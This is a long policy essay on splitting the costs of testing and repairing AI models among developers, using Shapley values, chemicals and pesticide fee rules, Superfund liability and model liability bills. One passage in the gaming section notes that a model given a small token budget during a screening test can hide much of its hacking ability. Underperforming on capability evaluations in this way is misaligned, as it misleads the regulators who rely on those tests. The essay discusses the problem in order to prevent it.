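The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953, charges each developer for the cost it adds to the group. That amount depends on who joined earlier, so the method averages it over every possible order of joining. Three developers can join in six orders. The figures below are in millions of dollars.

| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
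|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| A, C, B | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| C, A, B | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Average | 0.33 | 1.33 | 4.33 |

In the second row, for example, A pays for the first level and C for the other two, so B finds everything it needs already built and adds nothing. The general formula gives the same averages without listing the orders:

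share of developer *i* = sum of [(*s* − 1)! × (*n* − *s*)! ÷ *n*!] × [*c*(*S*) − *c*(*S* without *i*)]

The sum covers every group *S* that includes developer *i*. Here *s* is the number of members in the group, *c*(*S*) is what the group would pay for its tests, and 3! means 3 × 2 × 1. Four groups include B. On its own, B adds $3 million, with a weight of one third. When B joins A, it adds $2 million, with a weight of one sixth. B adds nothing to a group that already includes C. Its share is therefore $1 million plus $0.33 million, as in the table.

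When costs come in levels like these, a shortcut is to split the cost of each level equally among the developers that need it. Each of the three pays $0.33 million for the first level, B and C pay $1 million each for the second, and C pays for the third alone. *Sharing a polluted river network* (Dong, Ni and Wang, 2012) mentions airport landing fees as a prominent case of the same kind, since a small plane uses only part of the runway that a large one needs.

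The Shapley value passes the stand-alone test here, both for individual developers and for groups. It always passes if the cost a developer adds never rises as the group it joins gets larger. That condition could fail if a large group needed lawyers and security staff that two developers could do without.

C may still object, since it has the lowest revenue and pays 72% of the bill. A regulator that wants to consider ability to pay could use the levels and split the cost of each one by revenue. A would then pay half of the first level, B would pay 60% of the second because it earns $3 for every $2 that C earns, and C would still pay for the third.

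| Formula | A pays | B pays | C pays | Passes the stand-alone test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | $2m | $2m | $2m | No |
| Shares by revenue | $3m | $1.8m | $1.2m | No |
| Shapley value | $0.33m | $1.33m | $4.33m | Yes |
| Revenue within each level | $0.5m | $1.5m | $4m | Yes |

Splitting each level by revenue seems a reasonable compromise, because the richest company pays the most for any level it uses but nothing for levels it doesn't need. But it saves C only about $330,000, because most of C's bill is for the third level, and only a subsidy would reduce that part.

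These formulas divide the cost of building the tests. Under the Shapley value, each developer pays the full cost of running the tests on its own model, because that run adds the same amount to the bill whatever order the developers are added in. If each run costs $100,000, each developer's share rises by $100,000.

### If B has closed

Suppose B goes out of business before paying its $1.33 million. The suite still costs $6 million, because C's model needs the first two levels anyway. A and C have at least three ways to cover B's share.

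If A and C split B's share equally, A pays $1 million and C pays $5 million. This triples A's bill to its stand-alone cost, so A no longer gains anything by taking part. If they split B's share in proportion to what they already owe, A pays $0.43 million and C pays $5.57 million. They could also recalculate the Shapley value without B. They would then split the cost of the first level equally and C would pay for the rest, so A would pay $0.5 million and C would pay $5.5 million.

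Recalculating the shares without B is the easiest option to defend, because A and C each pay what they would have paid if B had never been in the scheme. The result is also the same whether B disappears before or after the first invoice. The cost of testing B's old model would be a separate item, and neither A nor C needs that work for its own model.

It would be worse if C closed. A and B together could buy everything they need for $3 million, so any formula that charged them the full $6 million would fail the stand-alone test. Somebody else would have to pay for the third level, or nobody would build it.

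### A base model and its derivative

A, B and C built their models separately, but when one model derives from another, the two developers may also have to divide the cost of a repair. *Sharing a polluted river* (Ni and Wang, 2007) studies a similar problem, in which a river runs through several regions in a row and an agency sets the cost of cleaning each region's segment. Waste flows downstream, so a region may not have caused all the pollution in its segment. By analogy, the developer of a base model is upstream of a company that modifies it.

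Suppose a modified model has a flaw that costs $900,000 to repair. Ni and Wang's first rule, local responsibility sharing, makes each region pay for its own segment, so the modifier pays the full $900,000. Their second rule, upstream equal sharing, divides the cost of a segment equally between the region it is in and every region upstream. The modifier and the base model's developer would then pay $450,000 each. For a longer chain, with the companies numbered from the base model down and *cₖ* as the cost of repairing company *k*'s model, the second rule is:

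share of company *i* = *cᵢ* ÷ *i* + *cᵢ₊₁* ÷ (*i* + 1) + … + *cₙ* ÷ *n*

With two modifiers in the chain, a $900,000 repair to the last model would cost all three companies $300,000 each.

Both rules make the base developer pay for any repair to the base model. Dong and colleagues add the opposite rule, downstream equal sharing, which divides the cost of a river segment equally between its region and all regions downstream. They argue that downstream regions benefit from the water they receive and should accept some responsibility for it. Under this rule, a modifier that had downloaded a free model would pay half of a $900,000 repair to that model.

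Li and colleagues restate Ni and Wang's proof that local responsibility sharing is the only rule with three properties: it covers the whole bill, it gives the same result whether two bills are added together before or after they are divided, and it never charges a region whose own segment costs nothing to clean. Hardly anyone would object to the first two, so the dispute is about the third. Anyone who thinks the base developer should help pay to repair a derivative has to accept that a company can owe money when its own model needs no work.

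Li and colleagues also propose a family of rules between the two extremes. The company with the faulty model pays a chosen fraction of the repair bill, and the companies upstream split the rest equally. If the fraction is one half, the last company in the three-company chain pays $450,000 and the other two pay $225,000 each. Li and colleagues show that this one-half rule is the Shapley value of one natural version of the problem. That result depends on how the problem is set up to represent each party's responsibility, so it doesn't establish that one half is the right fraction for AI.

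Evidence about where the flaw began would be a better basis for setting the fraction. The river papers often have to assume that nobody can trace the waste, but evaluators can at least run the same test on the base model. If the base model fails in the same way, the modifier probably inherited the flaw. If it passes, the modifier probably introduced it. Mixed results are also likely, for example when a weak safeguard in the base model becomes much weaker after further training.

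*Allocating the costs of cleaning a river* compares expected and median responsibility under this kind of uncertainty. Suppose evaluators think it equally likely that the base developer is responsible for none of the flaw, 10% of it or 80% of it. The expected share is 30%, so the base developer would pay $270,000 of the $900,000. Under the median share of 10%, it would pay $90,000. The expected share depends on the highest estimate, but the median would still be 10% if that estimate were 20% instead of 80%.

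Dong and colleagues leave out how the parties might react to a rule, a serious omission for open-weight models. Under upstream equal sharing, anyone could download a model, strip out its safeguards and leave the original developer with half of the repair bill. That rule better suits a commercial partnership, such as the one Moonshot described for Cursor's use of Kimi K2.5, because the base developer can choose its partners and charge them for the risk. Local responsibility is the safer default for modifications the base developer never agreed to, unless a test shows that the flaw predates them. The EU's one-third compute threshold can't settle the split because it only determines which company has legal duties.

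### Shared safety data for chemicals in the EU

Chemicals regulators have divided bills like these for years, often for substances that were on sale long before the rules existed. Under REACH, the EU's main chemicals law, companies that make or import a substance must register it with safety data. Companies registering the same substance normally have to share data and submit it jointly, which reduces repeated animal tests.

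The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2016/9* (2016) governs how companies divide the cost of required information. Under Article 4(1), a company has to share only the cost of information it must submit, and the same limit applies to administrative costs. If the companies cannot agree on a formula, Article 4(3) requires each to pay an equal share of the costs required for its own participation.

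Together, these two provisions appear to give the Shapley value in the example. A would pay a third of the first level and nothing for the others, B would pay a third of the first and half of the second, and C would pay the rest. The comparison is fairly close, because REACH also requires more data from companies that make or import more of a substance.

Article 4(4) requires a way to refund earlier participants when a newcomer joins. If a fourth developer, D, also needed the first level, each share of that level would fall from $333,333 to $250,000. D would pay $250,000, and A, B and C would each get back $83,333. The companies may take into account that some refunds would cost more to process than they are worth. Under Article 4(6), a company that has stopped making a substance may still owe part of the cost if the authorities later decide to evaluate the substance. An AI law with a similar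 provision could charge a developer that had already withdrawn its model, as long as the developer still existed and had money.

The Commission adopted these rules after concluding that data sharing had fallen short of expectations in the 2010 and 2013 registration rounds, and that small and medium-sized companies had suffered most. A newcomer often has to rely on the earlier companies' account of what the tests cost. Agreements must therefore list the cost of each item of data and justify the administrative costs, and the companies must update these records every year and keep them for at least 12 years after the latest study. Existing participants can unanimously waive the itemised list, but a newcomer can still insist on seeing it.

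In a dispute, the European Chemicals Agency considers whether each side has followed the rules on openness and fairness. It can let a newcomer rely on existing data without an agreement, leaving the earlier companies to claim a share of the cost in national courts. This prevents an incumbent from keeping a competitor off the market through a dispute over money. An AI regulator would need a similar power if established developers owned the test suite that a new company had to use.

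### Arbitration and flat fees for pesticides in the United States

The main US pesticide law (FIFRA) relies more on bargaining. A company that wants to use a competitor's safety data to register a pesticide must offer to pay for the data. This requirement generally lasts for 15 years after the competitor submitted the data. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can also demand new data on a pesticide already on sale. The companies that sell it may produce the data jointly, and any company that neither helps nor supplies its own data risks having its registration suspended. If companies cannot agree on the price of existing data or their shares of the cost of new data, any of them can start binding arbitration.

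The statute requires compensation but gives no formula, so the parties have argued about the same choices that AI developers would face. The company that paid for the original tests tends to want equal shares, while a newcomer with few sales prefers shares in proportion to sales. If the data cost $4 million and the newcomer has 10% of sales, it would pay $2 million if the shares are equal and $400,000 if they are based on sales. Data owners have also asked for a payment beyond their costs because the newcomer reached the market sooner. An AI developer that had paid for the first version of a test suite could make a similar claim.

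Some pesticide companies objected to arbitration because courts can review the result only for fraud, misrepresentation or other misconduct, but the Supreme Court upheld the system in *Thomas v. Union Carbide* (1985). Arbitrators can adjust for unusual cases that a fixed formula would handle badly. However, companies can't predict the bill, and a small company may accept a poor offer to avoid legal fees. REACH's equal-share fallback is more predictable. An AI law could combine the two by letting arbitrators depart from a published formula only if they state their reasons.

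The United States also charges a flat annual fee to keep each pesticide registration in force. National Law Review's *EPA Announces 2027 Annual Pesticide Maintenance Fee Forms Available to Download* gives the 2027 fee as $4,875 per registration, with a cap on each company's total. If the owner does not pay, EPA cancels the registration without a hearing. The fee is the same for a 20-year-old product as for a new one, so the regulator can collect money between product launches.

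A flat annual fee per closed AI model would be simple to collect. It would fail the stand-alone test if an old model needed much less testing than a new one, though few people would dispute a fee of a few thousand dollars.

### The US fee for evaluating existing chemicals

EPA also evaluates the risks of industrial chemicals already on the market and charges their manufacturers, including importers. EPA's *Fees for the Administration of the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)* (2024) set the charge at $4,287,000 for each evaluation that the agency starts itself, with an adjustment for inflation due in October 2026. All the manufacturers of a chemical can form a consortium and decide their own shares. If they don't, EPA applies a formula:

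1. It divides the fee by the number of manufacturers to get a base fee.
2. Small businesses pay 20% of the base fee.
3. EPA ranks the other manufacturers by how much of the chemical they make, with number 1 making the least.
4. It multiplies the number of these manufacturers by 0.8 and rounds to the nearest whole number. Everyone with that rank or higher is in the top group.
5. The top group pays 80% of the remaining fee in equal parts, and the others split the last 20% equally.

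Suppose a chemical has 12 manufacturers, two of them small businesses. The base fee is $357,250, and the small businesses pay $71,450 each. That leaves $4,144,100 for the other ten to pay. Ten times 0.8 is eight, so the manufacturers numbered 8, 9 and 10 are in the top group.

| Manufacturers | Each pays |
|---|---|
| Two small businesses | $71,450 |
| Numbers 1 to 7 | About $118,400 |
| Numbers 8 to 10 | About $1,105,100 |

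The formula ranks companies by production, starting with the smallest, so that competitors cannot work out one another's production from their bills. But company 8 pays more than nine times as much as company 7, even if it makes only slightly more of the chemical. Company 10 pays the same as company 8, even if it makes 50 times as much. Charging each company in proportion to its production would avoid the jump but reveal more about its business.

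If a chemical has three or fewer manufacturers, EPA splits the fee equally, regardless of how much each produces. Groups that small could easily occur in frontier AI, where few companies may need the same test. Splitting the full bill for A, B and C this way would charge each $2 million and fail the stand-alone test.

EPA's fees are meant to cover about 25% of the programme's cost, and never more. Taxpayers pay most of the rest. If developers paid only a quarter of the $6 million suite, equal shares would be $500,000 each, half of A's stand-alone cost. Public money can therefore make even a crude formula tolerable, though taxpayers might reasonably ask why they should pay for tests of A's product.

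EPA's fee rule took three years and two rounds of public comment. Several industry groups favoured charging by production volume, which they thought would be fairer to smaller manufacturers. Some wanted four fixed fees based on REACH's tonnage bands. EPA refused because it could not predict how many manufacturers would fall into each band, and so might not collect enough. With fixed fees, each company knows what it will pay, but the regulator is unsure of its income. Dividing a fixed total gives the regulator a known income but leaves each company unsure of its share.

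According to EPA's list of exemptions, companies that make less than 2,500 pounds of a chemical a year generally pay nothing, unless every manufacturer is that small. Some advocacy groups opposed the exemptions. EPA replied that they do not reduce the total it collects, since the remaining manufacturers split the same fee. An AI levy that exempted small developers would also collect the same total, so each exemption would raise the bill for the other developers.

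Even a carefully designed fee can lapse. Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* reports that EPA's authority to charge fees was due to expire on 30 September 2026, and that the agency had lost its chance to collect from the makers of five chemicals before then. In September, Congress extended the authority only until 11 December, according to Mondaq's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority*. In mid-November, a longer renewal was possible but not certain (Legal 500's *The “Blue Tsunami” Brings Both Familiar Shores And Uncharted Waters* (2026) describes the politics). Earlier AI models may need testing for many years, so a fee with a short expiry date would be a poor way to fund that work.

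### How developers could game each key

Every allocation key depends on data that mostly the developers hold, and each developer pays a smaller share if its own number looks smaller. The table gives the most obvious way to manipulate each key.

| Key | Data the regulator needs | How a developer could pay less | Possible safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | A list of companies | Join with others and count as one | Count every member separately |
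| Number of models | A list of models in use | Treat several versions as one model | A written definition of a new model |
| Revenue | Sales of each model or of all AI products | Sell the model as part of a larger product | Count the whole group's revenue |
| Training compute | Records of training and experiments | Leave out some of the work | Itemised reports that auditors can check |
| Users | Usage of each product built on the model | Count only the developer's own app | Usage reports from resellers |
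| Levels of testing needed | The cost of each level and a screening test | Make the model look less capable | Let the evaluator run the screening |

EPA already uses the safeguard in the first row. It counts each member of a consortium separately, so the members cannot pay as one company. It also averages production over three years, so a company gains little by cutting production just before the count. An AI levy could average revenue or users in the same way. The jump in EPA's formula still rewards small changes. If number 8 in the example fell just below number 7, it would save almost $1 million, and number 7 would pay that amount instead.

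Revenue is hard to assign to one model. A company that sells an AI assistant inside an office subscription can argue that customers are mainly paying for the word processor. Counting the whole corporate group's revenue would prevent this argument but also charge the company for software that has nothing to do with AI.

In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper and colleagues examine loopholes in compute accounting. They use the example of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that its developer said cost less than $6 million to develop. That figure left out the cost of training R1, a more powerful model that DeepSeek used to teach V3. A developer could similarly report very little compute for a very capable distilled model by leaving out the compute used to train its teacher. The EU's compute rules don't close this loophole.

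A developer could also train five versions, release the best and report only that one. Casper and colleagues want all five to count, and they criticise Frontier Model Forum guidelines that would leave out the discarded versions. Casper and colleagues would generally exclude open models that a developer gets free from someone else, because it is often impossible to establish how much compute went into training them. But a company could abuse this exclusion by publishing its own half-trained model and then continuing to train the "free" version. They suggest regulators might still count anything the same developer released in roughly the six months before the new project began.

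Compute used to test for dangerous capabilities should stay out of the total, because otherwise a developer that tested its model thoroughly would pay a larger share of the next testing bill. Casper and colleagues would let developers exclude compute used only to reduce risks to society, as long as they justify the exclusion in a report that others can audit. They expect some developers to label ordinary improvements as safety work.

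Their paper is about thresholds, where a false figure matters mainly if the model is near the threshold. With an allocation key, anything a developer leaves out of its report lowers its own share of the bill and raises its competitors' shares. Suppose two developers each used 10²⁶ operations and split a $6 million bill by compute. If one reports only half of its compute, its share falls from $3 million to $2 million, and the other pays $4 million. The other developer has a strong reason to challenge the figure, but it can do so only if it or an independent auditor can see the records.

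Training compute has the advantage of being already fixed for earlier models. A company can misreport the figure, but it can't lower it by withdrawing the model or moving customers to another product, as it can with revenue or users. The records for a model from 2023 may be incomplete, though, and Casper and colleagues accept that regulators will have to allow reasonable estimates. Compute is also a poor guide to how much testing an old model needs. A developer whose training run was wasteful could owe a large share of the bill even if its model needs only the first level of tests.

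The Shapley value avoids most of these accounting problems because it uses the cost of the tests and the list of models that need each level. Developers would argue about that list instead. C could save a lot of money by persuading the regulator that its model doesn't need the third level. If C ran the screening test itself, it could give the model a small token budget, and AISI has shown that a small budget can hide much of a model's hacking ability. An independent evaluator should therefore run the screening and give every developer's model the same token budget, large enough to show what the models can do.

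The choice of formula affects whether companies that build derivative models want to name the base model. Cursor launched Composer 2 without mentioning its base model, Kimi K2.5. Under upstream equal sharing, a modifier in that position would gain by naming the base model, because the base developer would then owe half the cost of any repair. The base developer would have an equally strong reason to dispute the connection. Local responsibility gives the modifier no such reason to disclose, so a regulator that chose it would have to require disclosure separately.

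## Liability for repair, and models whose developer cannot pay

Even when a formula sets each company's share of a repair bill, a bankrupt company can't pay and a foreign one may ignore the invoice. The United States has dealt with missing payers at toxic waste sites since 1980, and England has done so at unsafe blocks of flats since the Grenfell Tower fire in 2017. For AI there are only proposals so far, several of which borrow from older schemes in other industries.

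### How the US toxic waste law works

The Comprehensive Environmental Response, Compensation, and Liability Act of 1980 (CERCLA, often called Superfund) lets the EPA clean up a contaminated site and bill the companies responsible, or order them to do the work. Because it covers cleanup costs rather than compensation for people who fell ill, it is a closer precedent for AI remediation than an ordinary injury lawsuit is.

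At a Superfund site, EPA can pursue the current owner or operator, anyone who owned or ran the site when the waste arrived, companies that sent waste there, and haulers who chose the site. EPA's *Superfund Liability* describes their liability as retroactive, strict, and joint and several.

*The Liability Scheme*, a guide by the law firm Wiggin and Dana, says liability is retroactive, so it covers waste dumped before 1980, even if the owner ran the site lawfully at the time. Courts rejected companies' objection that this punished them for the past, because the pollution still needed cleaning up and Congress could rationally charge the companies that had created it and profited from it.

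Liability is also strict, so a company cannot defend itself by showing that it took care or followed industry standards. According to the EPA, the government only has to show that the company's waste was of the same type as waste found at a site with a leak, not that the company's own waste leaked. Under an equivalent AI law, a developer would have to pay for repairs even if it had followed every safety practice known in 2023.

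Joint and several liability lets the government collect the whole bill from one company if nobody can separate the harm each company did. Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Miami Drum Services, Inc* (1987) summarises a typical ruling, in which the companies had to prove that the harm was divisible.

A company that has paid more than its share can sue the others for contribution. Under the statute, courts divide the cost by whatever fairness factors they consider appropriate. Many use a list that Al Gore proposed as a congressman in 1980, although Congress never enacted it. The factors are whether the companies' contributions can be distinguished, how much waste each company sent, how toxic the waste was, how involved and careful the company was, and whether it cooperated with the authorities. A company's care therefore affects its share, even though it is no defence to liability.

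Wiggin and Dana put the average cost of a clean-up started by EPA at about $30 million in the 1990s, and note that the companies' disputes over their shares of the cost often led to long and expensive litigation. Suppose three companies, X, Y and Z, used a site that costs $30 million to clean up. X caused 50% of the contamination, Y 30% and Z 20%, and X is now bankrupt.

| What the court decides | Y pays | Z pays | The public pays |
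|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can divide the harm, and Y and Z cover X's share in proportion to their own | $18m | $12m | Nothing |
| The harm is divisible, and each company pays only for its own part | $9m | $6m | $15m |

The decision on divisibility therefore determines whether other companies or taxpayers cover the missing $15 million. CERCLA also set up a trust fund for sites whose responsible companies cannot pay or cannot be found, according to the Congressional Research Service. Taxes on chemical and oil companies financed the fund until they lapsed at the end of 1995. Congress did not bring them back until 2021 and 2022, so for much of the time in between, ordinary taxpayers covered most of the fund's costs.

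### The Burlington Northern ruling

The U.S. Supreme Court's 2009 decision in *Burlington Northern and Santa Fe Railway Company v. United States* made it easier for companies to limit their share of cleanup costs. Brown & Bryant, a pesticide distributor in California, had spilled chemicals for 28 years and then gone bankrupt. Two railway companies had leased it part of the land, and Shell had supplied some of the chemicals.

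The trial judge worked out the railways' share himself. They had owned 19% of the land and leased it for 45% of the time, and the chemicals spilled there accounted for about two thirds of the clean-up. He multiplied these figures to get about 6%, then raised that by half, to 9%, to allow for error. An appeals court found the evidence too unclear to divide liability. The Supreme Court restored the 9% share by eight votes to one, although nobody could calculate exactly how much contamination had come from the railways' land.

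The method is rough. Mugdan (2010) devotes an article, *The Burlington Court's Flawed Arithmetic*, to the method's equation. Applying the equation to Brown & Bryant's own land shows one problem. That land was 81% of the site, in use the whole time, and contaminated with all the chemicals, so its share is 81%. Adding the railways' 6% gives 87%, which leaves 13% assigned to nobody.

The Court also ruled that Shell owed nothing. Faegre Drinker (2009), a law firm, explains that a company selling a useful product does not "arrange" for its disposal just because it knows customers will spill some. Because Shell was not liable and Brown & Bryant was bankrupt, the government had to pay most of the cost. Evans (2010) expects the ruling to make such costs harder to recover in other cases.

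A court dividing the repair bill for Composer 2 might likewise accept an estimate based on Kimi K2.5's share of the training compute and the flaws that both models have. By analogy with Shell, however, a developer that sells a useful model would not have to pay just because it knew that some customers would run it without filters, unless a statute expressly required it to.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

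A waste site has a boundary, so engineers can measure the chemicals, remove the soil and eventually declare the work finished. Nobody can declare an open-weight model fully repaired, because people may have copied the original to thousands of private drives. The government can send its own contractors to clean up a dump whose owner has disappeared, but to repair a closed model it needs the weights and somebody who knows how to run them.

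Harm from a model is also harder to trace than pollution. Chemicals found in groundwater narrow the search to companies that used the site, but many models could have written the same fraudulent email. A rule that charged every company whose model could have written it would cover most of the industry, and under joint and several liability the richest developer might have to pay for frauds that did not involve its models.

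The comparison works best for a flawed model on known servers, where a court can identify the developer, the modifier and the host, and one of them can repair it. CERCLA's rule for buyers would also be useful there. A new owner of contaminated land is liable unless they investigated the land properly before the purchase and meet certain conditions afterwards. A similar rule for AI would have given SpaceX a financial reason to test Composer 2 before buying Cursor.

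### An AI Superfund

*Building an AI Superfund* (Frazier, 2024) proposes charging AI companies for public costs that are too widespread to address in a legal case about one site or one model. Frazier, a legal scholar, took the idea from Vermont's Climate Superfund Act, which charges large fossil fuel companies for part of the damage climate change does in the state.

In his main example, cyberattacks rise over five years and investigators trace a meaningful share of them to advances in AI. The models' developers would then pay part of what the state spent on recovery. He would also charge large companies that replaced workers with AI very quickly, to help fund retraining and family support. He compares developers to carmakers, which don't pay for accidents that are entirely the driver's fault but must recall defective cars and compensate people injured by them.

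Frazier thinks dividing the bill may be easier than it seems, because Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI together accounted for 45 foundation models, some with more than 100 million monthly users. But counts of models and users do not measure harm. A tonne of carbon dioxide causes the same warming whichever company's oil produced it, whereas one model with weak safeguards may do more damage than ten popular ones with strong safeguards. Frazier admits that his scheme depends on somebody assigning the costs fairly and accurately, which he calls a big "if". He advised lawmakers to watch what happened in Vermont before writing an AI version.

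An AI Superfund could charge for earlier models the way the climate laws charge for past emissions. It would pay for the damage but not necessarily for repairing the models that caused it. A legislature would have to add testing and repair to the fund's permitted uses.

### What has happened to the climate laws

Frazier wrote that Vermont hoped to know the amounts by mid-January 2025. According to a tracker by the law firm Pillsbury, the state's cost assessment is now due in January 2027, and the first demands for payment in about July 2028. New York passed a similar law in 2024 that sets a fixed total.

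| | Vermont | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions that count | 1995 to 2024 | 2000 to 2024 |
| Companies that pay | Those responsible for over 1 billion tonnes | Those responsible for over 1 billion tonnes |
| Total charge | Not yet set | $75 billion |
| First instalment | At least 20% | 8%, with the rest over 24 years |
| Status in autumn 2026 | In force, but under challenge | Struck down by two federal courts, with appeals filed |

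Under New York's law, a company responsible for 2% of the covered emissions would have owed $1.5 billion. It would have paid $120 million at first and then $57.5 million a year.

On 31 August 2026, Judge Brenda Sannes ruled for 22 states and several industry groups that had challenged New York's law. She relied mainly on a 2021 appeals court decision that New York City could not use state law to recover climate damages from oil companies. New York replied that its legislature had passed this law and that the law charged for past emissions without regulating future ones. She rejected both arguments and held that the federal Clean Air Act overrides the state law, according to The Legal 500's *New York Defendants To Appeal Decisions Striking Down New York's Climate Change* (2026). Patrick Parenteau, a law professor quoted in Mother Jones' *A federal judge just killed New York's $75 billion climate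 bill* (2026), says the 2021 decision did not bind her and that other courts have severely criticised it.

On 23 September, Judge Kevin Castel reached the same result in a case brought by the federal government and permanently barred New York from enforcing the law. Both judges also held that charging for foreign companies' emissions would interfere with US foreign policy. New York appealed both rulings on 23 October.

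A Supreme Court case, *Suncor Energy v. County Commissioners of Boulder County*, could affect the appeals. Mondaq's *Second Decision To Block New York Climate Change Superfund Act Issued* (2026) describes the main question as whether federal law prevents local governments from suing fossil fuel companies for climate damages under state law. The justices heard the case on 5 October and had not ruled by 20 November. *How 3 Pending Cases May Reshape State GHG Liability Rules* (Andrée, Christensen and Paul, 2026), published that day, says the ruling could decide whether New York's law survives. Some legislators in other states are not waiting for the ruling. Mother Jones' *Judges keep striking down climate laws. Some states are fighting back* (2026) reports that Minnesota has introduced a bill and that lawmakers in Washington and Connecticut plan to propose their own.

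These rulings leave open the possibility of an AI Superfund. They depend on the Clean Air Act and on a long history of federal control over pollution that crosses state borders, and Congress has passed no comparable law for AI. If it did, AI companies could make the same argument. The foreign policy ruling is a more immediate concern for a state that wants to charge Chinese developers such as Moonshot for their open-weight models.

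Neither judge decided whether it was fair to charge companies for what they did before the law existed. Mondaq's *U.S. District Court Strikes New York Climate Change Superfund Act* (2026) notes that Judge Sannes left the due process and takings claims undecided because she could resolve the case without them. The rulings therefore offer little guidance on how far back a state could charge AI developers for past conduct if it copied the climate laws.

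### Two model bills

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, offered state legislatures another approach by publishing model bills. These are draft laws that have no legal force unless a state enacts them, with or without changes. Two of the bills deal with harm from frontier AI models.

The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* would treat frontier models as products, so an injured person could sue over a defect. It would cover any harm occurring at least 90 days after the law passed, "regardless of when the frontier AI model at issue was developed or released". If the law took effect in 2027 and a defect in GPT-4o injured somebody in 2028, OpenAI could not avoid liability on the grounds that it released the model in 2024.

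The bill gives developers of older models some protection, because courts would have to consider the state of the art at the time of the developer's conduct. But following the usual practice of the time would not be a complete defence, and courts would also consider how the developer monitored and maintained the model after release. Retesting a model after improving it, fine-tuning it or changing how people use it would count in the developer's favour. The bill doesn't mention retesting an unchanged model after somebody discovers a new attack.

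The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act, is stricter but covers only very large harms, such as at least 100 deaths, or more than $1 billion of property damage within 12 months. The developer would pay even if it had been careful and the model had no defect. Deaths from several models by the same developer count together, so 60 deaths from an old model and 45 from a new one in the same year would reach the threshold.

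The ARCH Act has no clause on models released before it takes effect. A developer could cite the US presumption against retroactive laws to argue that a court should not apply the bill to them. For open-weight models, the bill limits a developer's liability for other people's use of the weights to five years from release. If the bill did apply to Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, Meta's liability would end in July 2029, even if people were still running copies.

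| | Product liability bill | ARCH Act |
|---|---|---|
| When a company pays | A defective model causes harm | A model causes catastrophic harm |
| Who can be liable | Developers, distributors and deployers | Frontier developers only |
| Models released earlier | Covered for later harm | Not mentioned |
| Dividing the cost | By causal contribution, part in the defect, access to information and closeness to the harm | By causal contribution and closeness to the harm |

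Both bills use joint and several liability. Under the product liability bill, someone harmed by a defect in Composer 2 could try to collect from Moonshot, Cursor or Fireworks, as long as that company's conduct was a direct enough cause of the harm. If Moonshot ignored the judgment, the other two might have to cover its share. Under the ARCH Act, Fireworks would normally be exempt as a host. That bill covers only developers that have done a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations, so Moonshot would also be exempt if it had never done one.

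The product liability bill excuses the original developer if somebody else substantially alters the model and the alteration causes the harm. The developer has to prove both, and it can't use this defense if it knew or should have known that its release would enable the change. Thousands of modified models without safeguards are already in circulation, so the developer of an open-weight model could hardly claim that it didn't foresee someone removing the safeguards. The bill is much tougher on the developer than local responsibility, which would hold only the person who removed the safeguards liable.

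Under both bills, no one pays until harm has occurred. The bills give a developer a reason to repair a dangerous old model but don't require it to, and they don't create a fund to cover developers that have closed.

### Objections to strict liability

In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan, a Yale law professor who also co-wrote the proposal to regulate companies instead of models, prefers negligence to strict liability. Under negligence, a company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. One of his objections to strict liability is that developers can't charge for many of the benefits their models bring to society. For example, a model that finds software flaws helps people who never pay for it. Strict liability would make the developer pay for every attack that used the model, which might discourage it from offering this ability at all.

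Another objection concerns developers that can't pay. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets whose model could cause $200 billion of harm. The developer can choose among three safety programmes, and the table shows what each would cost it under strict liability.

| Programme | Price | Chance of catastrophe | Developer's price plus expected loss | Price plus expected harm to society |
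|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100m | $4bn |
| Basic | $10m | 1% | $60m | $2.01bn |
| Advanced | $50m | 0.5% | $75m | $1.05bn |
| Comprehensive | $200m | 0.1% | $205m | $0.4bn |

The developer can't lose more than its $5 billion, so it would choose the basic programme, although the comprehensive one is much better for society. Under negligence, a court might excuse a developer that had chosen the advanced programme. The developer would then pay $50 million and face no liability, so it would prefer the advanced programme to the basic one.

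However, negligence liability only partly solves the problem in this example. Even with no safety programme, the developer's expected loss is only $100 million, so a purely self-interested company would not spend $200 million to avoid it. Regulation could require the comprehensive programme, or someone else would need a reason to insist on it.

The most important objection for earlier models is that fear of being sued may discourage a developer from testing them. A bad result can help an injured person prove that the model caused the harm. It can also show that the developer knew of the danger, which may lead to punitive damages. A developer avoids creating this evidence if it never retests its old models. Ramakrishnan thinks strict liability makes the problem worse, because causation becomes most of what the victim has to prove. Strict liability could even favour releasing open weights,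 since victims can trace an attack more easily if the model ran on a server with usage logs.

Supporters of strict liability can reply that it makes evidence of carelessness less important, so a company has less to fear from its own records. Ramakrishnan accepts this only in part, because punitive damages would still depend on what the company knew. The product liability bill addresses the problem more directly by requiring developers to keep test results and incident reports for at least six years after release. If a developer couldn't produce them, a court could assume they would have hurt its case. This would discourage developers from destroying records, but one that had done enough testing before release might still prefer not to test the model again.

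Under negligence law, too, a developer may be liable for a flaw it did not know about. Ramakrishnan quotes a 2014 ruling by Pennsylvania's Supreme Court, *Lance v. Wyeth*, that a drug company breaches its duty if it keeps selling a drug it knows or should know is too harmful for anyone to use. By analogy, a developer that kept an old model on sale after outsiders had publicly reported a serious flaw could not defend itself by saying it had not checked.

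US evidence rules also give some protection to companies that make repairs. After an injury, the victim generally can't use a later repair as proof that the company was negligent or the product was defective. But the rule often doesn't cover the investigation that led to the repair, and developers may fear that evidence most. A legislature could extend the protection to voluntary retests of earlier models, as long as the developer reported the results to a regulator and promptly fixed any serious flaw.

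It isn't clear how strong this fear is in practice. In July 2026, Anthropic searched over 141,000 old test runs and published the incidents it found, even though each could have led to a lawsuit. But when a company decides not to look, the public doesn't hear about it. Ramakrishnan concludes that liability cannot be the main safeguard and that a government body or independent experts should have the power to make sure developers investigate.

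### When other developers cover the rest

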